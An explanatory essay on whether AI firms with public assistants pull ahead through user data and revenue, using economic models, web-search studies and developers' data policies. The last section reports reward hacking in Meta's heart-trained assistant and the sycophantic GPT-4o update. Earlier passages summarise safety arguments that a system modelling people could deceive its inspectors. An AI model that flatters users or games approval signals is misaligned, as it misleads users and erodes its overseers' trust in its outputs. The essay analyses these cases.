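# Do AI firms that serve the public pull ahead through user data and revenue?

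## What is the claimed feedback loop, and why does it matter for technical-only AI?

A data flywheel is a loop in which people's use of a product yields data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more use. In AI, people mostly use the term when discussing general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, which talk with the public about any subject. The firms behind them collect conversations, ratings and payments, and may use all three to build better models. If the loop compounds, the firms with the most users pull further ahead each year, and a firm that stays out of the public market falls behind in capability as well as income. That would be a problem for technical-only firms, which limit their AI to science, mathematics and engineering and offer no general assistant, and for anyone who wants more developers to work that way.

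OpenAI and Periodic Labs show the contrast. OpenAI's ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers in December 2026, as Faisal reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026), so roughly one user in twelve pays. OpenAI had already reported more than a billion active users that July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Periodic Labs has no such user base. Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs* recounts that Liam Fedus, a co-creator of ChatGPT, and the materials researcher Ekin Dogus Cubuk founded it in 2025 to build AI systems that run experiments in automated laboratories. One early customer is a semiconductor manufacturer that has trouble getting heat out of its chips. Periodic is building software agents to help the manufacturer's engineers interpret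 their experimental data, according to Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for 'Scientific AI Advances'*.

OpenAI can learn from a billion people's questions, while Periodic can learn from a few companies' engineers and its own laboratories. Periodic said in its launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), that the data from its laboratories "exists nowhere else".

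*The race for human-AI interaction usage data is on* (Van Hautte, 2024) gives one of the plainest statements of the flywheel claim. Van Hautte, a co-founder of the software startup TechWolf, argued that the leading developers had already used most of the suitable public text and would next look for training data in how people used their models. More usage would improve the models and better models would attract more usage, which could end in a near-monopoly. Van Hautte's precedent was web search, where Google first got ahead with a better ranking algorithm that worked on public data and then, in Van Hautte's account, kept and widened its lead by learning from its users. Van Hautte thought the improvements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's main model, looked iterative, and conceded that no AI company had yet exploited the loop well, so the claim was still a forecast in 2024.

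### Why a developer might stay technical-only

Periodic's narrow focus looks like a business decision. In Physics Today's *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI*, Cubuk explains that solid-state physics depends on experiments and that building a laboratory inside a big software company was proving difficult. Another developer might stay technical-only because a promise, an agreement or a rule requires it. The argument for such a restriction comes from AI safety research and is older than ChatGPT.

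In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant asked safety researchers to put more effort into AI systems that do not model people. They used "human model" to mean whatever a system learns about human preferences or behaviour from what people say, do and approve of. Their main worry was that human models make a system's work harder to check. Suppose an AI system designs a new city's transit network, and people inspect the design before anyone builds it. A system that knows a great deal about people may produce a design that suits the inspectors better than the passengers. A design that looks good is stronger evidence of a good design if the system knows about transport but little about people. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with an exam, where a student who has practised on past papers will score well, but the score is a poorer guide to what the student knows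 about the subject.

Kumar and Garrabrant's second worry was about bugs. Any first version of a powerful system may contain mistakes, and a faulty system that understands human psychology accurately is better able to hide its activity or manipulate its operators than one that knows only about puzzles. They did not think these arguments were decisive. A transit network is for people, so even the description of the task contains information about them. Modelling people may also be the best way to do well on many of the tasks anyone would want such a system for.

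*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) described a concrete version of technical-only AI called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools, which inspect a model's inner workings, to make sure its reasoning stays within those subjects. Such a model could be very good at technical problems but poorly equipped to deceive people. Hubinger thought that the best STEM AIs, pushed to the limit, would probably acquire goals at odds with people's, but hoped that the absence of human modelling would make this easier to prevent.

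Both texts are about how to build a system. A restriction on firms goes further by limiting what a developer offers, but it is looser in one respect, because it may not restrict the training data. Periodic Labs meets the commercial definition of technical-only, yet Cubuk describes its work as combining physics with large language models, which learn from human writing. By Kumar and Garrabrant's reasoning, those language models probably contain models of humans. *Keep The Future Human* draws the line elsewhere. It would rule out full artificial general intelligence and superintelligence but allow narrow systems, passive "oracles" that answer questions, and general systems up to human level, so it could permit a general assistant.

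Hubinger judged each proposal on safety, training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A proposal is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use its training method without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system would fill the economic niches that people want advanced AI to fill.

On training, Hubinger thought the answer for STEM AI would depend on how hard technical problems proved for machine learning, compared with domains such as language and robotics. The evidence from mathematics was encouraging by 2025. The mathematics company Harmonic reported in *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence* that its model Aristotle had produced formally verified solutions to five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

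Hubinger worried more about performance, because confining a system to technical problems could massively limit its uses. But progress on problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology might bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, so someone who wants AI mainly for those gains would give up little. STEM AI still could not help with alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, because its safety depends on never thinking about people. Technology might then advance quickly and make powerful AI easier to build, without matching progress in making it safe.

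Hubinger assesses STEM AI without considering user data, and weighs the cost of training and the usefulness of the product separately, once each. According to the flywheel claim, the two are linked, because a narrower product attracts fewer users, who supply less data and money, which makes the next round of training harder for the firm to afford relative to its competitors. If so, a restriction that a firm could bear in its first year might be ruinous by its fifth, and the firm would be increasingly tempted to break it.

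### What use yields, and where it enters training

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict what comes next. The model gains most of its knowledge of language, facts and programming in this stage, which requires no users.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. This trains the model to behave in a particular way, for example to follow instructions or write in the format a laboratory needs.

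In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a reward model, a second model that developers train to predict how highly people will rate a response, or from a verifiable reward, an automatic check such as a software test or a machine-checked proof.

Users of a general assistant can supply these stages with data, preference signals and revenue. The data are their conversations, which show what people ask and where the model fails. For example, when an engineer pastes an error message back into the chat, the model's developer gets a realistic task and a failed attempt at it, which it can turn into a fine-tuning example or a reinforcement learning task.

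Preference signals show what people like. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, lists several ways in which chatbots gather them: users choose between alternative responses, edit or bookmark a response, or click a thumb up or down. These clicks are natural training data for a reward model. A reward model trained on thumbs is very nearly the kind of human model that worried Kumar and Garrabrant, whose example is a highly accurate predictor of people's yes-or-no approval. Such a model is also among the most valuable by-products of a general assistant, so a restriction that prevented firms from building it for safety reasons would also give up some of the assistant's value.

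Revenue differs from both because it isn't tied to a subject. A subscription bought for help with emails can pay for computer chips, researchers or a chemistry laboratory. A rival without users can also get money from investors, as Harmonic did when it raised $120 million in one round at a valuation of $1.45 billion. A firm might therefore outspend every rival while learning almost nothing from its users' conversations. It could also learn a great deal from those conversations even if it lost money on every one.

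Hagiu, who teaches at Boston University's business school, distinguishes two ways that data-driven products in general learn from their users. Across-user learning pools many users' data to improve the product for everyone, while within-user learning uses one person's history to improve it for that person. An assistant that remembers a chemist's projects and preferred notation becomes harder for that chemist to leave, but it doesn't become better at chemistry for others. Van Hautte's essay relies on both kinds of learning. Van Hautte argued that even if usage data brought only modest gains in quality, a model could still use past conversations to suit its user better than any rival could. That personalization may well keep customers, but it does little to widen a gap between models on technical problems, except through the money those customers pay.

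### The links that must all hold

A capability gap is the difference between two firms' models on a named set of tasks. For the data flywheel of a general assistant to open a widening capability gap on, for example, chip-design problems, each of these links has to hold:

1. Use yields a signal. Hagiu calls feedback loops naturally strong where ordinary use reveals clearly what people value and the learning runs automatically, as in web search. They are naturally weak where use is hard to track or reveals anything useful only slowly, as in credit scoring.
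2. The signal improves the model. A pile of conversations is worth little if the developer cannot tell the good answers from the bad, or if the model could already do what the conversations would teach it.
3. The improvement reaches abilities that matter in technical work. Millions of ratings on holiday plans and cover letters might make a model clearer and more obliging without helping it to cool a chip.
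4. Rivals cannot get the same improvement another way. Hagiu thinks they often can: buying data is easier than acquiring users, and public data sets and open-source models make an unassailable position harder to build. The exception is an incumbent with truly unique customer data, which Hagiu considers rare.
5. The lead feeds further use. People have to notice that the model is better and change what they use because of it.

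For the feedback loop to help technical AI, improvements must both attract more use and carry over to technical work, and these requirements are hard to meet together. Better answers about heat in semiconductors will please semiconductor engineers, but there are few of them. The public will be more pleased by better answers about everyday matters, and the extra conversations that result may contain very little about semiconductors. The loop works most easily if ability is general, so that whatever makes a model better at ordinary requests also makes it better at engineering.

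The revenue channel depends on a similar chain of conditions. Serving users has to bring in more money than it costs, that money has to produce better models, some of the improvement has to reach technical tasks, rivals must be unable to raise similar sums, and the resulting lead has to bring in more revenue. The link to technical work is more plausible here than in the data channel, because a firm can choose to spend its income on science. The condition about rivals is more doubtful, because investors or industrial customers might fund a technical-only firm just as well.

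Some writers use "data flywheel" to mean something else. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use it to describe a company that builds an application on somebody else's model. As the company gains experience, models from the same family become cheaper for it to adapt, which gives it a reason not to switch. Because the analysis holds the quality of the underlying model fixed, it can explain why customers stay with a supplier, but it has no bearing on whether the supplier's next model will be better at physics.

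### A one-off advantage, a constant lead and a growing lead

"Pulling ahead" can describe quite different patterns over time. Suppose OpenAI and a technical-only firm test their models every year on 1,000 new chip-design problems, which are equally difficult each year. In the first year, OpenAI's model solves 60 more problems than the other firm's because of what it learned from users.

With a one-off advantage, the difference might fall to 20 problems in the second year and to none in the third, because the technical-only firm has bought, generated or otherwise found a substitute for what its rival learned from users. With a constant lead, the difference stays at 60. User data keep helping, but each year's gain only replaces the part of the lead that the rival has closed. With a growing lead, the differences might be 60, 90 and 135. Van Hautte's near-monopoly needs something like a growing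 lead, and so does the idea that a restriction puts a firm further behind every year. Which of the three patterns occurs depends largely on the loop gain, the share of an initial quality lead that returns as further lead after one turn of the loop.

Whether one firm is pulling ahead can depend on the unit used to measure its lead. Suppose the technical-only firm always reaches its rival's score exactly six months later. The rival's lead in months is constant, but the gap in problems solved widens for as long as progress is speeding up, then shrinks towards zero as both models approach full marks.

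## When does a lead in users grow, and when does it level off?

A lead in users grows as long as extra data keep improving the product and customers keep moving to the better product. It levels off when either effect weakens. *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) combines the two effects in a model of competing firms.

### Two firms that learn from their customers

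In the working-paper version of the model, Hagiu and Wright (2020) have an incumbent and an entrant compete on price over infinitely many periods. In each period all the customers buy from one firm or the other. A product has some value to customers even if its maker has no data, and its value rises as the maker learns from past customers. The firm's learning curve determines how much the value rises. In the basic version, the curve rises to a ceiling and then stays flat.

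Because customers bring data, a firm may sell below cost today to have a better product later. How much it will sacrifice depends on what its future learning is worth. Let s be the value of a firm's product without customer data. Let f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on be the value that learning adds now, one period from now, two periods from now, if the firm wins the customers every time. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the future counts. Each firm then has a score:

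s + (1 − δ)(f₀ + δf₁ + δ²f₂ + …)

Hagiu and Wright prove that the firm with the higher score wins the customers in the current period and every later one. Each win moves that firm further along its learning curve and strengthens its position until the curve flattens.

A firm with less data can still have the higher score. Suppose an incumbent has learned all it can, which adds $10 per period to what customers would pay. An entrant has no data, but each period of serving customers would add $4, up to a ceiling of $16. The products are otherwise equally good. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, learning adds $12.38 to the entrant's score and $10 to the incumbent's, so the entrant takes the market by selling cheaply until its product catches up. If δ is 0.5, learning adds only $3.75 to the entrant's score, and the incumbent keeps its customers. If the entrant's ceiling were also $10, the incumbent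 would keep them however patient everyone was.

The entrant can win only if it can charge less. If every product had to be free, customers would compare only current quality, and the entrant would never get started. Anyone challenging a free chatbot faces this problem, although a challenger can still spend money on more generous usage limits. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Pricing, Mergers, and Regulation Under the AI Flywheel Effect*, found a similar motive for low prices in a model where generative AI firms can increase their profits by charging less to collect more usage data.

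Hagiu and Wright also consider S-shaped learning curves, where data do nothing until a firm has some minimum amount, then help a lot, then stop helping. If learning becomes easier for both firms, for example because someone publishes a large data set, who benefits depends on where they are on the curve. If neither firm has reached the minimum, the data set lets the incumbent gain its advantage sooner. If both are already on the steep part, it shortens the time the incumbent can stay ahead, which helps the entrant. Developers of language models start with enormous amounts of public text, so they are probably past the flat beginning of the curve.

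Oxera's *Data-enabled learning* (2021), a plain-language account of Hagiu and Wright's research, explains that the value of learning from customers had largely disappeared in speech recognition. It attributes this to better AI and public data sets, which had reduced the need for unique customer data.

The model is deliberately simplified so that one firm serves everybody in each period, whereas in reality several general assistants have many users at once. It is therefore more useful for understanding what strengthens or weakens a data lead than for predicting how many firms will survive.

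### Memory and expectations

Brcic (2025) argues in *The Memory Wars* that an assistant's memory, a form of within-user learning, locks people in more deeply than ordinary business software does, because someone who leaves loses a shared history that rivals cannot easily copy. Brcic expects the value of this history to grow faster than its depth. The essay has no measurements to support this and leaves even basic ones to future work, such as how long a person takes to become equally productive with a new assistant.

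In Hagiu and Wright's model, within-user learning means that each firm has a separate learning curve for each customer. The same scores determine who wins, but the winner earns less than it would from an equal amount of across-user learning. Customers who look ahead know they will have less bargaining power once a firm knows them well, so they insist on a lower price now, a discount that other customers don't get.

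A technical-only firm can benefit from this kind of lock-in too. Hagiu gives the example of ChatGPT Enterprise, which a company can customise so that it improves as employees use it, without passing what it learns to the general model. For the same reason, Periodic Labs' agents might become hard for a chipmaker to replace.

Memory matters more when a firm also pools its users' data. Suppose two new firms offer free assistants, with no data yet. Pooled data would add $5 to the value of an assistant, and a user's own history would add $3 after one period. Someone who wants to build up a history with one assistant will prefer the one they expect other users to improve. If people expect the better-known firm to win, that firm has an advantage before it has learned anything from its users. By Hagiu and Wright's formula, if δ is 0.9, the other firm's assistant has to be at least $2.70 better to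 be sure of winning. If either kind of learning were worth nothing, expectations would make no difference and the better assistant would win.

Some other models of the flywheel focus on contracts and prices. Gurkan and de Véricourt (2022), in *Contracting, Pricing, and Data Collection Under the AI Flywheel Effect*, use a two-period model of a firm that hires a specialist to build its algorithm. User data may change how hard the specialist works to improve the algorithm.

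Xu and colleagues, who studied companies that adapt another developer's AI model, also use two periods. The developer may charge a low fee at first to keep such a company as a customer, but its hold on the company weakens if the company's experience is also useful with rival models. A two-period analysis can show that early use affects the later product or choice of supplier, but not whether a lead levels off or keeps growing.

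### Calculating the loop gain

A small calculation can separate a lead that settles from one that keeps growing. Let q be the gap in quality between two firms' models on a named set of tasks. Let x be the natural logarithm of the ratio of their users, which is 0 if they have equally many and about 2.3 if one has ten times as many. Some of the gap, q₀, has nothing to do with users and comes from things like better algorithms. The rest comes from user data:

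q = q₀ + b·x

Here b is the quality gained for each unit of x. Users also respond to quality, and c measures how strongly:

x = c·q

Replacing x in the equation for quality gives q = q₀ + bc·q. If bc is below 1, the gap settles at

q = q₀ / (1 − bc)

The product bc is the loop gain. An initial lead of 1 attracts users whose data add bc to the lead. That extra lead attracts more users, whose data add (bc)², and so on. The table gives the total lead as a multiple of the initial one.

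| Turns of the loop | bc = 0.3 | bc = 0.9 | bc = 1 | bc = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 1.43 | 4.69 | 6 | 9.93 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 6.86 | 11 | 32.2 |
| Resting point | 1.43 | 10 | none | none |

With a loop gain of 0.3, the lead ends up 43% larger than it began and nearly reaches that size within a few turns. With a loop gain of 0.9, it ends up ten times as large as it began, but is still less than seven times as large after ten turns. If each turn takes a year, an observer could easily mistake this for a lead that will never stop growing. With a loop gain of 1 or more, the lead never levels off, and the formula for q no longer applies.

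In practice, b and c will change as the firms grow. On an S-shaped learning curve, b is small at first, large in the middle and small again at the end. The loop gain could therefore exceed 1 for some years and then fall below it. A lead would then accelerate at first and level off later, so rapid growth in a lead is weak evidence of how large it will become.

A firm may also have more users for reasons unrelated to quality, such as a famous name or being the default on people's phones. If this adds x₀ to the logarithm of the ratio, the gap settles at (q₀ + b·x₀)/(1 − bc). The loop then multiplies an advantage from marketing or luck just as it multiplies one from a better model. Revenue from the extra users can also widen the gap by paying for more computing power.

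### When a restriction sets the ratio

The calculation changes for a technical-only firm because it does not compete for general users, so the quality of its model does not affect how many it has. The restriction to technical users determines x, and the gap is q₀ + b·x, without the division by 1 − bc. The missing users still put the firm at a disadvantage, but that disadvantage does not compound.

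Here x should measure useful data rather than users, because a technical-only firm has no general users, which would make the ratio infinite, but it does have customers, experiments and other sources of data. Suppose a general-assistant firm has 100 times as much useful data, and that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of data improves the model by the same amount. If both firms double their data every year, the ratio stays at 100, and the part of the gap between their models that comes from data stays constant. If the larger firm doubles its data every year while the technical-only firm adds only 50%, the ratio rises to about 420 after five years. The part of the gap that comes from data grows by the same amount each year and is about 31% larger by the end.

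So the gap can keep widening without any feedback, just because one firm collects data faster than the other. Feedback can also persist among technical customers. If the general-assistant firm also sells to engineers, the technical-only firm may lose some of them, and their data, when its model falls behind. Restricting a firm to technical work therefore removes the feedback loop from everyday uses, such as holiday plans and cover letters, but leaves a smaller one from technical uses such as chip design.

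How the gap changes depends largely on whether returns to data are logarithmic, which is an empirical question. If data stop helping beyond some point, the quality gap due to data closes once the technical-only firm reaches that point, even if its rival still has 100 times as much data. If quality instead rises with the square root of data, the gap widens as both firms gather more data, even if the ratio between their amounts stays the same. The gap is 9 when the firms have 100 units and 1 unit, and 12.7 when both have twice as much.

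### Evidence from web search

Researchers have measured these effects best in web search, which Van Hautte took as a precedent for AI. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, estimated how much data improve a search engine (b) and how strongly users respond to its quality (c).

To measure the value of data, Allcott and colleagues used internal logs from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They took 43,991 queries that had not appeared in the logs for a year and followed each one over the next year. They measured quality by the click-through rate, here the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result. They counted only the changes in clicks that they could trace to changes in the top result, because clicks can also change when different people search. For example, the people who look up a news event on the first day differ from those who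 look it up a month later.

The click-through rate rose almost logarithmically with the number of searches for the same query. Going from one search to 5,000 raised it by an estimated 6.1 percentage points, or about half a point for each doubling. If Bing had Google's data, its average click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to a predicted 24.8%.

The researchers ran a field experiment with 2,354 desktop users, almost all of whom mainly searched with Google, to measure how users respond to the quality of search results. They paid some of the Google users to switch to Bing for two weeks, and used a browser extension to reverse the order of Bing's ordinary results for part of this group. These people noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's market share among them was only 3.4 percentage points lower than among the others paid to switch. The standard error was 2.9, so the true effect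 could be zero or as much as nine points.

Combining the two estimates gives something close to a measured loop gain. When Allcott and colleagues let search quality respond to changes in market share, those changes became only about 1% larger, which corresponds to a loop gain of about 0.01. When they simulated a rule that gives Bing all of Google's search and click data, Google's share of the US desktop market stayed at 88.9%.

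Most of Google's lead would then have to come from something other than user data. Many of its users do prefer it, some strongly, but many also had little idea how good Bing was. Of the Google users offered $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks, 58% accepted, and a third of those kept Bing when the payments ended and they had to choose again. Allcott and colleagues estimate that Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24% if people paid attention, knew the quality of both engines and could switch without effort. So a firm can evidently keep a very large lead in users with hardly any help from a data loop.

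Allcott and colleagues call the analysis of data more speculative than the rest of their work. It relies on strong assumptions and covers only new queries, so applying it to very popular ones means extrapolating. The experiment excluded mobile phones, and the participants were better educated and richer than the average American. Microsoft supplied the logs, and three of the five authors used to work at Microsoft Research. A fourth, Matthew Gentzkow, has done litigation consulting for Google and belonged to a Microsoft-funded research network. The finding suits Google, which has long maintained that the returns to data are modest.

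Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion that sounds quite different in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*. They worked with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich, which kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for the same queries using different amounts of its user data, from 0.1% to 100%. Human raters scored a sample of the results without knowing which engine had produced them.

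For popular queries, the search engine Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about a fifth of its data, and they were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic, its results were much worse than Google's but were still improving when it used all its data. Klein and colleagues concluded that making large search engines share their data was necessary for more competition, though probably not sufficient. They could not tell whether Cliqz would have caught up with Google if it had received more data. Cliqz announced its closure shortly after the experiment.

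The two studies are compatible. Klein and colleagues tested whether data improve search results, but not whether better results would lead anyone to switch search engines. Allcott and colleagues also found that data improve results, but they predict little effect on market shares because the improvement is modest and users respond weakly to it.

The two engines also differed in size. Bing has about a ninth of the US desktop market, so seeing everyone's searches would double its data roughly three times. Cliqz was far smaller, so it would have needed many more doublings to reach the same amount. Allcott and colleagues also fitted their curve to new queries, which start out rare, and Klein and colleagues saw steady gains on rare queries too.

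How rare a query is depends on the size of the search engine. On Bing, queries made fewer than 100 times in a year accounted for 38.7% of searches. On Cliqz, 56% of traffic came from the rarest group of queries, which the engine received about once a week. Google may receive the same query many times a day. A small firm is therefore short of data on a larger share of its queries, and a learning curve that barely hurts an established second-place firm can badly hurt a tiny entrant.

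### Replacing or sharing the leader's data

A firm that loses access to a leader's data can make up some of the loss by collecting its own. Lei, Chen and Sen (2024), in *Trade-offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, analysed an experiment at a Chinese technology company that had been using the leading search engine's autocomplete service. The company switched the service off for some of 2.3 million users over 108 days. Clicks on its search suggestions fell by 4.6% on average, but the loss shrank from 8–9% in the first three weeks to around 4% in the last few, so a short experiment would have overstated the lasting damage by a factor of two. The suggestions improved most for queries on which the company had gathered more of its own data.

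This is encouraging for firms without a leader's data, but the company could learn from about 100 million monthly users of its search suggestions. A technical-only firm would have to rebuild with far fewer users.

Governments have tried to weaken data leads by making Google share its search data. In July, Southern (2026) reported in *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* that binding EU rules require Google to give anonymised search data to eligible rival search engines and to AI chatbots that search the web. A technical-only firm that offers neither a search engine nor such a chatbot would presumably get none of this data, while a firm with a general assistant might gain another source.

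A US court found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, and both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the enforcers object to letting Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Allcott and colleagues' results suggest that these arrangements matter more than data because they keep people from trying other search engines.

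Sharing can also weaken the firms it is meant to help. In Hagiu and Wright's model, an entrant that expects to receive the incumbent's data has less reason to cut prices to collect its own, and customers can end up worse off. Similarly, Lei and colleagues found that relying on the leader's suggestions seemed to slow the company's own learning.

### From search to language models

In *Layered Data, Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) argues that studying one product at a time misses how feedback loops entrench large AI firms. Radsch works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. Google has 15 products with more than 500 million users each, and data from one can improve another. Search queries can inform language models, and data on how people use office software can improve assistants. Radsch adds that firms in this position set the terms on which others get data. Website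 owners, for instance, fear that blocking Google's AI crawlers will make them less visible in its search results.

This is a fair objection to relying on search alone. Allcott and colleagues measured what search data do for search, and their loop gain of about 0.01 leaves out anything those data do for Gemini. But Radsch does not estimate how much data from one product improve another. Radsch infers that the benefits compound rapidly from AI companies' enormous market value and funding, which investors might equally justify by revenue, chips or talent. Radsch also found that exclusive deals between AI developers and outside data suppliers are extremely rare. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues the opposite, that developers can get training data from open sources or buy them in a thriving market, so access to data does not currently keep newcomers out.

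Language models differ from search engines in a way that could raise or lower the loop gain. A click on a search result mainly improves results for that query and similar ones. Training a language model on a conversation changes the same network that answers every other question, so one user's correction might help with many tasks. That could make user data more valuable than in search. It could also mean that a small firm's model learns the general lessons from far fewer conversations, after which a larger rival's extra data would add little.

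User feedback is probably a worse signal for AI developers than clicks are for search engines. Someone who clicks on a link and stays there has usually found what they wanted, but someone who likes a model's explanation of heat flow in a chip may not know that it is wrong. AI developers also learn from their users more slowly. A search engine can update its click counts continuously, while a developer has to train and release a model, and some of the data are out of date by then.

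Users might respond more strongly to the quality of AI models than to that of search engines. Few people compare search engines systematically, but a company choosing a model for chip design can test several on its own problems. If engineers switch readily, c is larger in the technical market than among the public, and a technical-only firm with a better model could win customers quickly but also lose them just as quickly.

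The search studies also suggest that a technical-only firm would most miss data on specialist questions. These resemble rare queries, for which Cliqz's results were still improving when the data ran out. But everyday conversations may contain few specialist questions, so a general assistant's lead in data useful for technical tasks could be far smaller than its lead in users.

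## How do conversations become training data, and what do they improve?

A general assistant's lead in useful data is also smaller than its lead in users because developers do not train on every conversation. Which conversations they may use depends mainly on whether the user is a private individual or a business.

### Which chats developers may train on

OpenAI may train on what individuals write in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. If someone who has opted out rates a response with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. By default, it does not train on anything from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software.

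Google may train on a user's Gemini chats while a setting called Keep activity is on, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Reviewers also read some of these chats, judge whether Gemini's responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. If a user turns the setting off, Google stops training on future chats unless the user sends feedback, which also lets Google use the last 24 hours of chats. Google promises business and education customers of Google Workspace that it won't train generative models on their content without permission, and it does not train the models behind Workspace's AI features on their ratings either.

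Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions if consumers allow it or submit them as feedback, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*. It may also use conversations that its safety systems flag, for example to train models that detect misuse. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, which gave consumers this choice in 2025, excludes businesses, governments, schools and API users.

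Meta's researchers have described in detail how the company trains on chats. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used reactions to Meta AI and analysed the chats in de-identified form under the platform's terms of service. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) used chats with the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, after filtering out material that could identify someone.

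The exemption for businesses probably keeps much of what companies' engineers ask out of the training data. If an engineer asks ChatGPT about heat in a chip through an employer's account, the conversation isn't used for training by default, though the same engineer's holiday plans, typed into a personal account, may well be. Personal accounts for coding tools do supply some technical data. A technical-only firm may face the same limit, since its customers are companies that will want the same protection.

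### From a heart to a training signal

Users of Meta AI can leave a heart on a response. Han and colleagues chose to train the assistant on these hearts because they wanted a signal that was common enough to collect, easy to interpret and linked to lasting satisfaction. New users who left hearts on a 10 percentage point larger share of responses on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs up, the same difference went with 5% higher odds. This is only a correlation, and enthusiastic people may be more likely both to leave hearts and to come back.

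Users leave a heart on only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages. The researchers built a set of a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the assistant's response, and a label for whether the user had left a heart. They included extra examples with hearts so that these made up 10% of the set.

A very large user base helps at this step. If the 100,000 hearts came from different messages, Meta would have needed about 100 million messages to collect them. A firm with only technical users, 10,000 of them each sending 20 messages a day, would need 500 days to collect as many hearts, assuming engineers leave them as often as the public does.

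The researchers then trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a response would get a heart. Given one response that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. They also used it to score ten earlier versions of the assistant, and its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in heart rates in Meta's live tests. So the reward model can also help Meta decide which versions to release, even if Meta never trains the assistant on hearts.

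But the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones, and Han and colleagues thought it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. It also tended to give refusals lower scores, even when they were appropriate, because people rarely respond to a refusal with a heart.

To guard against these faults, the researchers combined three objectives, each with its own reward model and set of prompts. Two of the reward models were trained on paid annotators' judgments, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The third predicted whether a user would give a response a heart. The researchers started from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's open language model. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses, the relevant reward model scored them, and training made responses like the highest-scoring one more likely. A penalty kept the model close to the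 starting version.

Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. The researchers gave hearts a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate one and 0.3 in the aggressive one. Each training run took a day or two on 256 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small job for a large developer.

Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions and recorded reactions to at least a million prompts for each. The moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the aggressive version 28% more. That is an increase from about 1,000 hearts per million responses to about 1,097 and 1,280, respectively. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version runs from an increase of less than 1% to almost 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many.

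### Side effects of training on approval

The most visible change was in tone. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat.

Scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These drops mean that training for hearts made the model's responses less like what annotators considered helpful, but the scores have no natural zero, so the percentages don't measure how much helpfulness was lost. The share of responses to adversarial prompts that broke safety rules rose from 11.4% to about 13% in both versions.

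People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned to say "bye" more often. The word appeared in 0.7% of the baseline's responses, 2.0% of the moderate version's and 2.8% of the aggressive version's, sometimes in phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!". In one chat, the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. The moderate and aggressive versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, which would be a serious loss for an engineer who has left out an important detail.

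This is reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without doing the job better. It is a mild case of the problem that worried Kumar and Garrabrant, whose transit planner learned to satisfy the inspectors better than the passengers.

A more serious case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

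OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and down. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thought user feedback had probably increased sycophancy further, because people sometimes prefer agreeable responses. But the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, so the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings alone contributed. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

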